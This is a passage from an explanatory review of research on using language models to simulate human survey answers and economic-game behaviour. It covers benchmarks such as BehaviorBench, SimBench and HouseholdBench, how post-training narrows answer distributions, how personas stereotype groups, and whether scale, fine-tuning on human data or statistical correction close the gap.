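The *BehaviorBench* comparison by Huang and colleagues includes newer models and can separate playing games from predicting how people play them. The human data come from MobLab, an online platform for economic games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, who decides how much to return. The data also cover the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a game about risk and the beauty contest.

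In one test, the model read the rules and chose an opening move many times. In another, it predicted how people's moves would be distributed. The table gives the average distance from the real human distribution in each test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 2. The last two columns show how often the model won the beauty contest against people and its score on multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad, a contest for school students.

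| Model | Distance of its own moves | Distance of its stated distribution | Beauty contests won | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 12% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 10% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 16% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 17% | 78.4% |
| Centaur | 16.9 | 32.3 | 4% | 37.7% |

The four general-purpose models described human play about three to four times as accurately as they imitated it. Part of this gap arises because a model that makes nearly the same move every time will be far from a varied population, even if the move is typical, whereas a model describing the distribution of moves can include that variety. Still, anyone who judged these models by their own moves would greatly underestimate what they can predict about people.

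Errors also depend on the game. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to people when proposing a division in the ultimatum game (a distance of 14.8) and was furthest from them in the prisoner's dilemma (45.3). The small Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, with a distance of 41.0 in the ultimatum game and 18.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. A good match in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model will match people in another.

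To win the beauty contest game, players have to predict what others will choose. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. If everyone reasons without limit, they all choose 0. But if a real group averages 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who chose 0 loses to anyone who came closer. The models could see the group's average from each earlier round, and the best model won 17 percent of the time. Whether that is a good result depends on the size of the group, since an average player in a group of six would win about as often.

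GPT-4.1 won 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 won 8 percent, even though GPT-5.4 scored higher on the economics questions, 95.6 percent to 78.4. Skill at textbook economics evidently does not guarantee good guesses about what people will do. The models played against recorded human moves, so the test can't show how people would have reacted to the models.

Huang and colleagues also had the models predict individual players' moves. When the models were given a player's earlier rounds of the same game, the best one was off by 17.7 points out of 100 on the next move. When they were given only the player's moves in other games, the lowest error was 24.8 points. Park and colleagues had found that a two-hour interview hardly helped to predict how someone would play. A person's past play in the same game seems to be the most useful information for predicting their next move.

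### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur shows the opposite pattern from the other models in the table. Its own moves were closer to people's, but its stated distributions were by far the worst. This is because its developers trained it to make the choices people make, not to describe them.

In *Centaur* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices people made in psychology experiments. The training dataset, Psych-101, contains written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw, and what they chose. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 percent of the experiments involve maximising a reward, mostly by choosing repeatedly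 among options with unknown payouts. Another 23 percent are about decision-making and mental shortcuts, and 10 percent are about learning associations.

Binz and colleagues then tested the model on participants left out of the training data. Centaur predicted their choices better than the original Llama did, and better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists design for particular kinds of task. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and on some tasks from areas the training data did not cover.

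Later tests have been less favourable. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur's answers were almost as varied as people's, with a standard-deviation ratio of 0.93, but they often did not match those of the individuals it was simulating. When Gao and colleagues tested it on the 11–20 game, its requests also varied but did not follow the human pattern. Centaur therefore reproduces how much people differ better than it predicts what a particular person will do or how people will behave in an unfamiliar game. Its 4 percent win rate in the beauty contest is weaker evidence against it, because an accurate simulation of people should lose as often as people do.

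Centaur's developers presented it as a model of human cognition, a claim some critics reject. Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can predict choices well while violating known limits of the human mind. For example, most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas a language model can copy hundreds from its prompt. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) contends that Centaur provides no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, even data that did not come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a comparison based only on outputs would give a thinking system and an unthinking one the same score.

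People who only want forecasts can reasonably judge a model by its accuracy alone, as long as new situations resemble the training data. This approach fails when a human limit affects the outcome and the data contain few examples of it. For example, if a government simulates how applicants will cope with a long benefits form, a model that never loses track of an earlier instruction will make too few mistakes, however well it predicted choices in the laboratory.

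### What households expect of inflation

Central banks survey households about future inflation because expectations influence spending and wage demands. *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (Dalloul and Pfeifer, 2026) compared simulated answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two American household surveys and a survey of professional forecasters. One of the researchers describes the results in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026).

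In 2020, the median American in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations expected inflation of about 3 percent over the next year, and so did the median simulated respondent. But the human answers ranged from roughly −25 to +27 percent, while 95 percent of the answers simulated with Llama 3 fell within a two-point range. In the three surveys, between 44 and 70 percent of people gave an answer more than three points from the most common one, while almost no simulated respondents did.

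Detailed personas did not help, nor did instructions to ignore later events or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer suspect that the models were recalling published inflation figures and survey averages, which a prompt can't erase. They therefore used two "unlearning" methods to make a small Llama 3 model forget these figures. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the model worse at predicting the unwanted data. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to treat the same data as bad answers.

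Both methods restored most of the spread in the simulated answers. About 43 percent were now more than three points from the most common answer, compared with 44 percent in the New York Fed's survey. Forgetting may not be the only cause, however, because both methods also trained the model on data from individual survey responses.

The researchers then repeated an experiment in which people read economic information, such as the Federal Reserve's inflation target, and could revise their forecasts. The original Llama 3 made practically the same revisions whatever information it received. So did the model altered by negative preference optimisation, even though its answers had the right spread. In the model altered by gradient ascent, most simulated respondents lowered their forecasts by roughly as much as people did. But that model predicted the highest inflation expectations among graduates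 and people with high incomes, the reverse of the human pattern. Restoring variety to a simulated population therefore does not by itself match views to the correct groups or make respondents react to news as people do.

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, avoided much of the recall problem by using GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021 and so did not cover later British prices. The model still reproduced several patterns from the Bank of England's household survey, including differences by income, social class and housing, and a strong sensitivity to food prices. But its responses to different parts of the price index were inconsistent, with sudden jumps that Anesti and colleagues could not explain.

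Goldfayn Frank (2026) argued that disagreement among households is informative and affects how monetary policy works. The argument was an objection to one of the papers that treat the smaller spread of simulated answers as an advantage because it looks like less noise. If half of households expect 1 percent inflation and half expect 9, some will postpone purchases and others will hurry to buy. A simulation in which everyone expects 5 percent gets the average right but leaves out both groups.

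### What households do with their money

In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the circumstances and past behaviour of real American households and had the models predict what the households would report next. The 32 tasks came from six surveys and covered spending, income, work, housing and expectations. Some tasks involved a change such as a tax rebate, a stimulus payment or a job loss.

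The simplest baseline predicted no change. On numerical tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an error 12.2 percent smaller than this baseline's. Decision trees trained separately for each task reduced the error by 19 percent. The language model's result is strong given that it had no such training. The result was similar on data released after the models' training ended, probably because training text rarely contains a particular household's later answers.

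Beliefs were harder to predict. When households gave probabilities, for example for different rates of inflation, no model did better than repeating each household's previous answer. More than a quarter of these answers were exactly the same as before, and the models predicted changes too often.

The models also overestimated how strongly households respond to events. Asked what share of a permanent 10 percent rise in income it would spend or donate, the median household answered 5 percent, while the three leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent. Under standard economic theory, people should spend most of a permanent rise, so the models erred in the direction of the theory. The households were only stating their intentions, however, and might spend more in practice. In contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* that simulated households in models of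 the whole economy responded too weakly to trends. The two results may be compatible, since a prompt that announces a sudden change draws more attention to it than one that lists past figures.

Models have also had mixed results in simulating shopping decisions. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models correctly identified which combinations of brand and promotion attract buyers, with correlations above 0.85. They were much worse at predicting whether people would buy anything. Most gave the same answer under every condition or got the pattern backwards.

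Predictions that seem sensible for each household can add up to an unrealistic economy. In one *HouseholdBench* task, the models predicted whether unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later. About half were, but the three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of them. They also did not correctly identify anyone who stopped looking for work. In a labour market simulated from these predictions, almost nobody would leave unemployment, whatever the policy.

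## Why do different models distort people in similar ways?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes about people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini simulated the same 14,000 Europeans from 28 countries. On 12 of 15 attitude questions, both models' averages missed the human average in the same direction. Both simulated populations were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and less religious than the real population.

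Different models may distort people in similar ways because their developers train them on much of the same internet text and use similar post-training methods, and because researchers write similar prompts. The evidence for these causes is uneven because some researchers have changed a model or a prompt and measured the effect, while others have inferred a cause from the pattern of errors.

### Text written about people by others

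People rarely mention their demographic group when they write online. A blind woman who writes about immigration seldom says that she is blind, so the phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model prompted with an identity will therefore often describe the group as outsiders see it.

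Wang and colleagues tested whether models portray a group more as outsiders imagine it than as its members describe it. They studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, using 3,200 participants and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while others imagined what a member would say. The researchers compared the models' free-text answers with both sets using six measures of similarity, so the four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. When asked what life is like for the group in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

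Wang and colleagues suggest that white people are on that list because they seldom mention their own race, so the label "white" appears mostly when other people use it.

If the demographic label causes the distortion, using a name instead should reduce it, because names often appear beside text that their owners wrote. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a direct test would change the training text rather than the prompt.

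Training text also contains far more from some people than from others. In the European study, 20 percent of real respondents were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of simulated ones. People who don't care about politics rarely write about it, which could explain the gap. Post-training could also explain it, if users prefer replies that sound engaged and public-spirited. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different text.

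Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did. They attribute this to the training rule, which rewards models for giving a high probability to the text that comes next and so, they argue, favours common answers over rare ones. But the rule alone doesn't reduce variety. If 55 percent of the relevant texts support a policy and 45 percent oppose it, a model scores best on average by assigning exactly those probabilities. A model may still learn rare views badly, but much of the variety seems to disappear later, in post-training.

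### How post-training sharpens answers

In a common form of post-training, a reward r(y) scores each possible reply y, with higher scores for replies that people prefer. Developers also want the model to stay close to the original, so training seeks the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of a reply, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] to have the same value for every reply, which gives the standard result

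π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

When there are two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by the exponential of their difference in r/β. Suppose the original split is 55/45, or odds of 1.22 to 1. If r/β is one unit higher for the leading answer, training multiplies the odds by 2.72, which gives 3.32 to 1, or a split of about 77/23. If it is two units higher, the split becomes about 90/10. If r/β is instead one unit higher for the minority answer, that answer rises from 45 to 69 percent. Post-training can therefore change which answer leads as well as reduce variety.

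The formula illustrates a tendency, though equal rewards would leave the split unchanged. It can't predict the size of the effect in a real model because developers combine several kinds of training, usually stop before reaching the maximum, and reward helpful replies to all sorts of requests.

The best evidence of sharpening comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026). Jang, Kim and Lee tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. They gave each version five target distributions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and repeatedly asked it for one answer.

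| Version of OLMo-2 | Total variation distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example replies | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Further training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training, largely on computer code, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-trained version had a distance of 0.54. When Jang and colleagues gradually increased the instruction training's changes to Qwen2.5 from 0 to 125 percent, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The prompt stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that instruction training reduces variety, at least in models of this modest size.

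But reward can't be the only reason. Mistral's developers say they trained their 7B model on example replies without reinforcement learning, and its distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

The same narrowing appears in opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 persona-question pairs, 50 times each, and 57 pairs produced the same answer every time. Raising the temperature helps little when one answer dominates this strongly. For some of the artificial targets, restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

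Models lose variety in similar ways but do not always settle on the same answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction training concentrated models' choices of a number, but the favourite number differed between models. Similarly, in the European study, Gemini's simulated respondents trusted other people less than real Europeans do, while GPT-5-mini's trusted them more.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that post-training makes the distributions a model states more accurate but narrows the range of answers it gives when sampled. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate than post-trained models on questions that divide people. A researcher who samples answers from a post-trained model is therefore relying on an ability that post-training has weakened.

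Besides sharpening a model's answers, post-training can change which answer is most likely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. Post-trained models generally assigned lower probabilities to what people did, although the average differences were small. Their most likely answer also matched people less often, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only become more certain.

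### A persona becomes a consistent character

Political scientists call beliefs constrained when knowing one of a person's attitudes helps predict the others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Across the models, simulated attitudes were substantially more constrained than human ones. A single dimension explained too much of the variation in the simulated answers, and the secondary patterns that cut across it were missing.

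Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the traits in the persona. Constraint fell far more in the simulations than among people, so these traits accounted for more of the links between simulated attitudes than between real ones. A real conservative may oppose gun control and support a wealth tax for reasons that no persona mentions, but the model has little information besides the persona.

The European study measured how much a persona determines the answers. Each persona contained 31 facts about a real respondent, including country, age, education and 21 personal values. The researchers split the variance of the answers into a part that these facts predict and a part that they do not, on a scale where the total human variance is 1.

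| Source of variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predicted by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

A simulated population can be both stereotyped and too uniform because simulated people with different personas differ too much from one another, while those with the same persona differ too little. The second error is larger on average, so the simulated answers vary less overall than human answers. But when the question was whether children should learn obedience, the differences between personas were so large that the simulated answers varied more than the human ones.

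Random error in human answers, which no persona could predict, doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained even when the researchers assumed that half of the human variance was error.

The models also relied heavily on facts that resemble the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether governments should reduce income differences, the value a persona placed on equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the predictable variation. Among real Europeans, it accounted for 14 percent, and country mattered most. Each prompt contained a single question, so the model's earlier answers could not have influenced the result. Removing the three most influential facts for each question eliminated about half of the variation that the persona explained, which confirms that the answers depended on those facts. However, the values always came last in the persona, which may have given them extra weight.

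Party has the same outsized influence in simulations of American politics. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) found that models rely heavily on party when they simulate opinions on 30 policies. In 26 of the 27 models for which they estimated ideological positions, simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones.

Simply mentioning a trait in a prompt can create a difference between simulated groups. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked nine models to answer as a man or as a woman and rate how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. Men and women should agree that claims such as "A circle is round" are harmless, but seven of the nine models produced a statistically significant gender gap on them. When asked for the average person's opinion,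 the models often gave a rating outside the range between their averages for men and women, although the average of a population made up of those two groups must fall within that range.

Models may distort people in similar ways because they first condense a persona into a general impression and then answer from that. *From Five Dimensions to Many* found this two-step process in the written reasoning of models that used people's personality test answers to predict their answers to nine psychological questionnaires. The simulated correlations between questionnaires closely resembled the human ones, so a summary can preserve a lot of real structure, but it will tend to lose whatever doesn't fit the general impression. Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model reaches an answer, and the idea of a consistent character remains a conjecture.

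Models can also fail to keep a character consistent outside a questionnaire. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed simulated people and then had pairs of them talk. In one of the nine small models they tested, pairs who both liked the topic reached an average agreement of 4.8 out of 5, but pairs who both disliked it reached only 2.6, although their views were equally close. The model gave its characters attitudes that were too orderly in the survey and did not act on them reliably in conversation.

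### The order of options and facts

Multiple-choice questions introduce errors that have nothing to do with opinion. Shor and colleagues summarise an early demonstration by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), who gave language models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The models tended to prefer certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers became close to uniformly random for models of every size, so the original pattern had largely reflected a preference for labels.

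The order of the facts in a persona also affects the estimates. In the reordering test described earlier, Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. The highest and lowest estimates differed by 6 to 20 points, and by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 policies. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points. Some of the variation may also have come from randomness in the replies. The result is still troubling, because a researcher normally uses only one order and can't see how much it affected the estimate.

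Listing the answer options in a fixed order pushes every simulated respondent in the same direction, so adding respondents doesn't cancel the error. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also became more realistic. The added variety contained some real information about opinion, unlike in the older test.

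These experiments show that question format changes models' answers. They do not explain why models share particular attitudes, since a preference for the first option favours whichever attitude is listed first.

### Remembered polls

Different models trained on the same published polls can look accurate on the same familiar questions and fail on the same new ones. Morris and colleagues saw such a failure when they asked simulated respondents whether local zoning rules should be loosened to build more homes. The simulation reversed the leading answer, exaggerated support for both positions and produced almost no "don't know" responses. The same approach had been much more accurate on approval of President Trump.

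Recall can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Newspapers usually report averages and totals, so a model that recalls one of these figures may give much the same answer for everyone. The inflation study by Dalloul and Pfeifer provides some causal evidence, because its unlearning methods restored most of the missing variety, although forgetting may not have been the only reason. The contrast between Trump approval and zoning is weaker evidence, since a new question may also be harder for other reasons.

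### Can these causes explain hyper-rationality?

Post-training is the most obvious possible cause, because developers reward correct answers and people often give wrong ones. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. Where a comparison was possible, the base model predicted people better in 213 cases and the post-trained model in 22.

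The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in games played only once, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also predicted the first round of longer games better. In the one-off games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. People's choices in such games are fairly close to it, with a correlation of 0.62. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and the post-trained models predicted this less well.

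The prompt format doesn't explain the difference, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received the same plain prompt. Post-training therefore changes how well a model predicts strategic behaviour, but these comparisons can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Binz and colleagues suggest that training models to reason correctly overwrites human biases that base models had learned. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest gaps between base and post-trained models, which is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it.

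"Hyper-rationality" describes only some of the models' errors, because a reward for good answers can favour fairness and cooperation as well as the choice that earns the most money. In Park's prisoner's dilemma, for example, the demographic simulation cooperated far more often than people did, although betrayal earns more. Sharpening would concentrate choices on whatever the training favoured, so it can produce too much cooperation in one game and too much calculation in another.

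The other causes explain less. Textbooks teach the solutions to famous games, so a model that recalls them could simulate players who are too skilled. A simulated person who is too consistent might also act on their beliefs more faithfully than real people do, as in Li and Ji's climate simulations. Both explanations have less support than post-training does. The order in which options are listed gives no reason to expect more rational choices.

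Experiments that change the model itself provide evidence that instruction training narrows the range of sampled answers and that post-training makes predictions of repeated games less accurate. Experiments on prompts show that persona facts and their order influence answers. It is still conjecture that unrepresentative text leads models to misportray groups, that a general impression makes attitudes too consistent, and that reasoning training removes human biases.

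## Will larger models, training on human data or statistical correction close the gap?

Post-training and personas with little detail cause part of the distortion, and making a model larger changes neither. But larger models contain more information about people, so only measurement can show whether they simulate people better.

### Larger models

The broadest test is *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. Its developers had 45 models predict how people's answers to each question were distributed. They scored each prediction by comparing its total variation distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option an equal share:

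score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction ÷ distance of a uniform guess).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes. A uniform guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62 percent is off by 8 points and scores 60, while one that predicts 40 percent is off by 30 points and scores −50. (In practice, the developers divided by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

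The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Each doubling of a model's size added roughly the same number of points, so each further point takes a larger increase in size than the last. Qwen2.5 scored 23.8 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 27.6 with 72 billion. At that rate, a model ten times the size of the larger one would score about 11 points higher.

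Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning first, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. The researchers suspect that careful deliberation is a poor way to simulate people who answer quickly and by rule of thumb.

The averages also don't show how much scores vary between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion polls, but 5.5 on choices between gambles and −19 on ratings of jokes. It scored 71 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38 on another.

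Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning, a part of post-training, raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss on the most divided questions. For a yes-or-no question, the turning point was a split of about 76 to 24. The researchers attribute this pattern to tuned models following the task better but giving answers that are too concentrated. They read option probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state distributions, so this difference in method may account for some of the effect.

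Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and other tests cover much newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 predicted answers to a personality questionnaire somewhat better than Opus 4.6 did, both for individuals and for the distribution of answers. Across the whole benchmark, however, the spread of Opus 5's predictions was only 0.53 times the human spread, compared with 0.54 times for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 32.4 percent of individuals' answers to the questionnaire, compared with 29.2 percent for the older GPT-4.1, but the distribution of GPT-4.1's answers was closer to the human one.

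Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found even less progress. They had 47 models play the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees and answer 68 questions about work. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on the accuracy of its answer distributions, the correlations between answers, the differences between groups and other properties. The newest releases, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored clearly lower than an earlier release in five of ten product lines and clearly higher in none. The best model scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as a real dataset, scored 0.824 without using a language model.

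This was a small survey, and the models ran with minimal reasoning. The score also can't rank the best models against people, since a second group of 100 real employees scored below those models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), the first version of the audit, made a stricter comparison. For a typical model, a simple classifier shown one simulated and one human questionnaire could tell them apart about 99 percent of the time. Instructing the models to avoid known biases, or showing them real people's answers, did not close the gap.

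### What happens when only scale changes

New models differ from old ones in many ways besides size, so Ziems and colleagues isolated the effect of scale with 85 base models that share one design and one body of training text. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and the computing power used to train them varied by a factor of 100. The researchers tested them on the World Values Survey, the experiments in Psych-101, and a study that has followed a group of Americans since 1986. For the last of these, the models predicted a person's answers in 2019 from their earlier ones.

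Errors fell steadily with more computing power on all three tasks. To see what this means for accuracy, Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open-weight base models with up to 70 billion parameters, then estimated how much more computing power further progress would take.

| Task | Best result so far | Target | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning experiment in Psych-101 | 72% correct | 90% correct | about 40 times as much |
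| Opinions in Myanmar | a distance of 0.48 from the human distribution | a distance near 0 | about 83 times as much |
| Americans' later lives | 65% correct | 70% correct | over 1,000 times as much |

For the life-course forecasts, they expect accuracy to level off at about 77 percent however large the models become.

Ziems and colleagues present these figures as rough magnitudes. The estimate for Myanmar is probably too optimistic because it is based on the distance falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a little more computing power would make the distance negative, which is impossible, so progress has to slow down at some point. The 85 controlled models are far smaller than commercial ones.

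Progress was less dependable for people who appear less often in the training text. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability explained 60 percent of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis. The link was generally stronger for places whose large cities appeared more often in the training text. Ziems and colleagues therefore advise researchers who study well-represented populations to start investing in simulation for uses such as pilot studies, but warn against simulating underrepresented populations.

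They expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the behavioural tasks. These include some choices involving risk, and a game in which similar options have similar payoffs, so players can learn about one option by trying another. After fine-tuning, larger models were still not significantly better than small ones on four of the five tasks that responded least to scale. They were better on two comparison tasks, so the training itself worked.

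Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, while most people simulate with post-trained products. Post-training can still make a larger model's answers too uniform, which would fit Park's results with a newer model. In *SimBench*, however, post-trained models did improve with size when they stated distributions. Scale may therefore help mainly when a researcher has the model describe a population instead of playing its members one at a time.

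A larger model also can't supply information that a persona lacks. In the Lithuanian survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a regression to predict each employee's answers from the 11 facts in their profile, such as age, position and size of employer. Its predictions were only 1.0 percent better than predictions based on the overall frequencies of other people's answers. They fitted the regression on just 163 people, so a better method might extract more from the profiles, but a model of any size would have little information to use.

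### Training on human answers

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, the largest dataset of this kind, with 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 social science experiments. They trained small open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

The study compared two training methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each participant's answer. In contrastive training, the model is given a participant's real answer and a different answer someone else gave to the same question, and learns to prefer the real one. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses.

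| Results on 40 new experiments | Distance from the human distribution | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, contrastive training | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Sampling error alone | 0.125 | – |

Before training, Qwen's distributions were no better than a uniform guess. Ordinary fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen and the limit set by sampling error, and made this small model's distributions more accurate than GPT-4o's. But it also made predictions of individuals worse, as usually happens when answers become more varied. Contrastive training was better than ordinary fine-tuning at predicting individuals but worse at matching distributions.

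The gains were much larger within familiar experiments. After training on three-quarters of the experimental conditions, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model predicted answers in the remaining conditions with a distance of 0.063, down from 0.219 and below the sampling error of 0.090. A model that gave the usual answers to each question regardless of the new message could also score well, so this result does not by itself show that the model can predict the effects of new interventions.

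Later tests confirm that training on human data improves predicted distributions more than predictions of individuals. Huang and colleagues included the Llama model from SocSci210 in *BehaviorBench*. Its simulated answers to the personality questionnaire were closer to the human distribution than those of any general-purpose model, but it matched only 24 percent of individuals' answers, against 31 percent for Claude Opus 5. In economic games, its error in predicting a player's next move was more than twice Opus 5's. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples of their own. This made predicted distributions 46 to 63 percent more accurate, but predictions of individuals only 4 to 12 percent more accurate. The training and test data came from the same sources, so these gains are weak evidence of improvement on new kinds of question.

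Centaur gives varied answers too, but on *SimBench* it scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

A developer can also train a model on published percentages, without individual records. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million distributions of answers from groups in about 40 European countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how the answers of a group, such as women over 60, differ from it. This is easier than simulating a poll from nothing, because a human survey has already supplied the national result.

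On new releases of familiar opinion surveys, Imam's model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84 percent of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. A statistical model that applies each group's usual departure from the national figure was right 77 percent of the time. On new questions, the Claude models were clearly more accurate, with total variation distances of 0.037 and 0.033 (lower is better), compared with 0.047 for Imam's model. Imam founded the company that sells the model and has not released its weights or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the test. But the result on new questions is easier to believe because it runs against the company's interest.

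Other studies also find that training carries over poorly to new questions. Kim and Lee fine-tuned a model on the General Social Survey. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, it filled in people's missing answers well but did worse on questions the survey had never asked. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on SubPOP, a collection of 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 American groups. SubPOP's developers had reported gains on new surveys and new groups. But in this test, the models' estimates of average opinion on two Pew questions were off by 45 and 33 percent, about the same as with ordinary demographic simulation. Their estimate of how many calories Americans eat was off by 181 percent.

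### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Researchers can correct an inaccurate simulation by surveying a few hundred people, measuring the simulation's error on them, and subtracting that error from the simulated result. This is called rectification. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey statistics from the 1980s and 1990s, when the predictions came from simpler models.

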